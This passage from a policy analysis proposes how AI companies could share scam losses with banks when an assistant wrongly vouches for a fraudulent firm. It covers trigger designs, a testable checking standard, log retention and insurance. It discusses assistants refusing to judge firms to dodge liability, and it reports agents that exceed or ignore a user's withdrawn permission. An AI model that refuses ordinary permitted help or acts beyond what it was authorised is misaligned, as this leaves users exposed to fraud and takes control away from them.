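American banks have no duty to refund the victim in Case A, so an AI company would have no refund to contribute to. Congress could create that duty, which banks have opposed, or it could make an AI company that failed a set standard pay the victim directly. If the company had to pay a third of the loss, the victim would get back $3,333 and still lose $6,667.

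### Whether the bank can recover from the AI company

Existing law gives the bank little chance of recovering money from the AI company. In England, a firm can claim contribution only from someone who is also liable to the victim for the same damage, and in Case A the AI company usually isn't. The bank could take over the victim's own claim, but it would inherit any weaknesses in that claim, including a $100 cap in the company's terms of use. A new rule would have to give the bank a separate right that those terms can't limit.

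Some people at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that regulators could produce the best behaviour by shifting liability. The UK's experience with receiving banks suggests that shifting liability can help, but an AI company would need to know which conversations ended in a loss. A rule could require banks to give the company this information even if it never made the company pay.

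The cost of settling disputes is a more serious objection. The average UK refund is about £1,050, and a third of that is £350, which is less than a few hours of a lawyer's time would cost. The rule will work only if firms can settle nearly all claims without arguing about them individually.

### What triggers the contribution

| Trigger | What has to be shown | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
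| Any false reassurance | The assistant vouched for the payee before the payment | Cheap to decide, and covers mistakes that nobody foresaw | The company stops judging firms |
| Failure to meet a set standard | The assistant vouched for the payee without making the required checks | A careful company can keep answering | Fraudsters learn to pass the checks |
| Ignoring a notice | Someone had reported the firm and the company did not act | The company had a clear chance to prevent the loss | The company owes nothing until someone reports the firm, and a new name starts the process again |

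Any of these rules must define reassurance. "This firm is authorised and safe to invest with" qualifies. "It looks legitimate, but I couldn't find it on the register" should not, because it tells the user what to check. A sensible test is whether an ordinary reader would take the answer to mean that the payee was genuine. A notice under every answer that the assistant can make mistakes shouldn't change the result.

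Legislators must also decide whether an AI company should be liable when its assistant fails to warn a user. Someone might mention a promised return of 20 per cent a month while asking for help with a transfer form, and the assistant might help without comment. The assistant has not vouched for anyone, but a competent adviser would have said something. A rule limited to false statements would be simpler, but it would leave this user's bank with no claim against the AI company.

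The set standard seems the best trigger for Case A because a company can meet it and still answer the user's question. The standard can also include notices by requiring the assistant to check a list of reported firms. The bank should have to show that the conversation took place before the payment, and the company should have to show which checks it made, since it holds the records of them.

### A standard that can be tested

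For investment firms, the required checks could be quite short. Before telling a user that a firm is genuine, the assistant would have to:

- look the firm up on the financial regulator's register and warning list for the user's country;
- compare the website and phone number the user was given with those on the register;
- ask how the firm made contact and what return it promised, unless the user has already said;
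- tell the user what it found, including that it found nothing.

The second check is necessary because fraudsters often copy the name and registration number of a real firm. An assistant that looked up only the name would tell the user that the copy was genuine. The question about contact and returns would help when users paste in only part of a conversation, since scam detection was much less accurate on partial conversations in Adnan and colleagues' tests.

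Registers don't cover builders or boot shops. For Case C, the assistant could compare the shop's web address with the retailer's known address and leave out sites that others have reported as fake. It could take helpline numbers only from the organisation's own website, which would have prevented the mistake that led Dave Gaudreau to a fraudster.

A regulator could pose as a customer and ask the assistant about invented firms, copies of real firms and honest firms. If the assistant vouches for none of 300 fakes, the regulator can be about 95 per cent confident that it would vouch for fewer than 1 in 100 similar ones. To pass, the assistant should also have to confirm most of the registered honest firms it is asked about, because otherwise an assistant that refused to judge any firm would get a perfect score. The regulator would need to keep the questions secret and change them regularly.

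Some people at the symposium proposed that an industry body certify agents, much as the card industry sets security standards for companies that handle card data. Payment networks could then refuse uncertified agents. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that industry standards can change faster than laws but may favour the companies that write them. Certification would do less for Case A, because a chatbot that only gives advice doesn't need access to a payment network. For such chatbots, a regulator would need another way to enforce the standard, such as fines or the contribution.

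### Protection for companies that meet the standard

If an assistant passed the tests and made the required checks in the conversation, its company could owe nothing even when the answer was wrong. This would remove much of the reason for assistants to refuse to judge whether a firm is legitimate. The banks would bear the remaining losses, or the victim would where no refund is due.

However, a protected company has no financial reason to do more than the standard requires. The regulator could raise the standard each year and withhold protection from a company that knew of a specific weakness and did not fix it. Withholding it on those grounds might discourage companies from looking for weaknesses, so the rule could give them, say, 60 days to fix any they report themselves.

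The detailed checks belong in guidance that a regulator can revise, not in a statute. Some people at the symposium warned that definite answers given now may become permanent. That concern is reasonable for a list of checks that fraudsters will study, but it doesn't justify leaving out the general duty.

### Chat logs and privacy

Whoever settles a claim needs the question put to the assistant, its answer, the time, the model version and a record of the checks. British victims have 13 months to claim and the bank can take up to 35 business days to decide, so these records would have to last about 15 months.

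Keeping every conversation that long would expose far more people than it helped. People ask assistants about their health and marriages, and a store of those conversations is a target for hackers and lawyers in unrelated cases. In 2025, a US court in a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, and the company objected on privacy grounds.

The company could keep only the exchanges in which its assistant judged a payee. It would need to detect these automatically, and would miss some. Alternatively, it could give the user a digitally signed copy of the answer and keep only a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text. The company couldn't read the conversation from the fingerprint but could later confirm that the user's copy was unaltered. This protects privacy better, but if the victim lost the copy, the bank would have no evidence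 against the company.

If an AI company can't produce a record it was required to keep, the rule should presume that it didn't make the checks the record was meant to document. Otherwise, the companies that kept the worst records would be the hardest to hold liable for losses.

The victim should not have to show the whole conversation to the bank. It may contain private information, or a remark that the bank could use to refuse the refund. An independent adjudicator could read the relevant part and give the bank only the time of the assistant's answer, the payee it discussed and whether the AI company met the standard. The bank would have to refund the victim before this review. UK and EU data protection law lets people request their own data, but a company generally has a month to reply, which is too slow for a five-day refund.

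One symposium participant suggested copying the US system for disputed credit reports. Consumers could then obtain the data behind an agent's decision, and developers might have to disclose what went into the model. The Consumer Bankers Association points out that credit disputes can be slow and that developers would worry about trade secrets. A record of one conversation and its checks would reveal much less than disclosing what went into the model.

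For agents, the record also has to show what the user allowed. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Colliander reports that Wells Fargo makes customers keep proof that they have withdrawn an agent's permission. A consultant asked what happens if the customer has this proof but the agent carries on anyway. The AI company is better placed than the customer to record both the withdrawal and what the agent did next.

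### How large the share should be

A court or adjudicator could set the AI company's share of the loss in each case by comparing fault, or by estimating how likely it is that the assistant caused the loss. Either method would be more accurate than a fixed percentage, but far too expensive for a £1,050 claim. A fixed percentage is more practical, although a firm that bears only part of a loss will skip some worthwhile precautions.

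If only companies that fail the standard pay, their share can be larger. A company that had to repay the banks' whole £9,900 in Case A would have a strong reason to make the checks. The banks would still have a reason to stop suspicious payments, because they couldn't know in advance whether an assistant was involved or had met the standard.

Sampling would make small claims affordable. Suppose 2,000 refunded victims in a month say they consulted the same assistant, and their refunds average £1,050, for a total of £2.1 million. An adjudicator examines 200 cases and finds that the AI company should contribute to 30 per cent of them. The firms apply that rate to the total, so £630,000 qualifies, and the company pays a third of it, or £210,000. Nobody has to read the other 1,800 conversations. The sample must be random, since a bank that could choose the cases would pick those with the worst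 answers.

### Caps

The UK limits refunds to £85,000, so an AI company's one-third share could not exceed £28,333. An annual cap on the company's total bill is harder to get right. It would protect a small company from a faulty update that gave thousands of users the same wrong answer. But a company that reached its cap in September would pay nothing for mistakes made during the rest of the year. A lower share above a certain total, perhaps a tenth instead of a third, would limit the company's losses without removing its incentive to prevent mistakes.

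### What the victim still has to do

The existing British duties can stay unchanged. It is reasonable to ask victims whether they consulted an assistant and to request a copy of the conversation, but a refund should not depend on whether they kept one.

The rule should not require users to question the assistant carefully. That duty would give banks another reason to refuse claims, and most people don't know which details matter. If the user left something out, the adjudicator can consider whether the assistant asked about it. The AI company should owe nothing if the user lied to get the assistant's approval, for example by describing the firm as a long-standing employer. A user who makes a false claim together with the fraudster should also lose the refund.

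In Case B, the main precaution is a human check on payments to anyone new, which Bank of America also favours. The check makes agents less convenient. The marketing professor Kacy Kim, whom Colliander quotes, observes that consumers approve goals and not every click. Requiring approval only when a payment to a new payee exceeds a set amount would keep most of the convenience.

### Assistants with no company behind them

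Some AI models are free to download and run on a home computer. If a user's own copy wrongly identifies a fake firm as legitimate, no AI company offered the assistant, so there is no company to pay the contribution. The Consumer Bankers Association raises the same problem for agents that people build themselves.

A few people at its symposium thought any new law should place duties on whoever builds the model. There would then always be someone responsible, but the builder of a downloadable model doesn't see the conversations, can't add a register check to copies already in circulation and may be in another country. The duty is better suited to the firm that offers an assistant to the public, including a start-up that uses a free model. If there is no such firm, the two banks would go back to paying half each, and the victim would get the same refund.

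Small firms are a bigger gap than home users because they may have no money to pay a claim. One option raised at the symposium is a state licence that requires AI companies to post a surety bond, which is a guarantee from an insurer or similar firm that future losses will be paid. Licensing is expensive, and the association says money-transmission licences across the US can cost more than $1 million and take two years to obtain. Another model is the fund that British motor insurers finance jointly to compensate victims of uninsured drivers, but larger AI companies would object to paying for careless competitors.

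### Insurance

AI companies could insure against these contributions. In the earlier example, the assistant answers 100,000 questions, and 30 of the people it wrongly reassures pay fraudsters £10,000 each. If the company had to cover a third of each loss after the £100 excess, it would owe £99,000, or about £1 a question. If it had to contribute only when the assistant failed to meet the standard, and the assistant had met it in 20 of the 30 cases, the company would owe £33,000, or 33p a question.

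An insurer would want to see the regulator's test results and could charge more for an assistant that performed badly. But one faulty update can affect every user at once, and several companies may use the same underlying model. Insurers can handle unrelated losses much more easily than thousands of claims with one cause, so they would probably limit their cover.

### Case A under three designs

The amounts below apply if the British reimbursement rules cover the £10,000 payment, the bank deducts the £100 excess, and the assistant vouched for the firm before the customer paid.

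| Design | Victim | Sending bank | Receiving bank | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks reimburse, with no contribution | £100 | £4,950 | £4,950 | £0 |
| Equal three-way split | £100 | £3,300 | £3,300 | £3,300 |
| Contribution only if the AI company failed the standard, and it did | £100 | £3,300 | £3,300 | £3,300 |
| The same design, but the company met the standard | £100 | £4,950 | £4,950 | £0 |

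The victim bears the same amount under every design. In the UK, the choice of design mostly affects the firms that pay and how many people become victims.

**Banks reimburse, with no contribution from AI companies.** This is the current British system and the simplest option, because nobody has to examine conversations with the assistant. But it gives the AI company little financial reason to improve its assistant. A fraudster who discovers how to make a popular assistant vouch for fake firms can keep using the method until the company chooses to fix it, and the banks may never find out why claims are rising.

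The biggest risk of splitting losses equally three ways is that the AI company stops its assistant from judging whether firms are fraudulent. In the earlier example, 57 of the 1,000 people considering fraudulent firms pay when the assistant gives its best judgement, and 120 pay when it refuses to judge.

| What the AI company does | Banks' cost with no contribution | Banks' cost with a three-way split |
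|---|---|---|
| Keeps answering | £564,300 | £465,300 |
| Refuses to judge firms | £1,188,000 | £1,188,000 |

On these invented figures, the split saves the banks £99,000 if the company keeps answering, but costs them an extra £623,700 if it starts refusing to answer. Banks would be better off without the split if they thought the chance of a refusal was more than about 14 per cent. If the split also halved the number of people the assistant wrongly reassured, that threshold would rise to about 23 per cent. Banks that want AI companies to share the cost therefore have a strong reason to consider whether the companies would start refusing.

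An equal split would also weaken the banks' incentives a little, because each bank would bear a third of a loss instead of half. Fraudsters might steer people towards assistants based abroad or with no company behind them.

A rule that makes AI companies contribute to losses only when they fail to carry out required checks gives them little reason to refuse requests, but it depends on a good standard for those checks. If the checks are too easy, fraudsters will set up firms that pass them, and banks will bear the losses as they do now. If the checks are too strict, AI companies may decide that refusing is cheaper.

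Disputes are most likely here, because the firms can argue about whether the assistant vouched for the payee, whether it made the checks and whether the standard required them. The sending bank's refund deadline should still apply during a dispute, so that the arguments don't delay the victim's refund. If the AI company doesn't respond within a fixed time, it should automatically owe its share.

All three designs leave a gap when the reimbursement rules don't cover the payment, for example because it went through the victim's own crypto account. The bank then owes no refund, so the AI company owes no contribution. Legislators could close part of the gap by making a company that failed the standard pay its share directly to the victim, who would recover £3,333 instead of nothing. The victim would have to bring the claim without a bank's help, so the rule would need an adjudicator who is free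 for consumers and can obtain the company's records.
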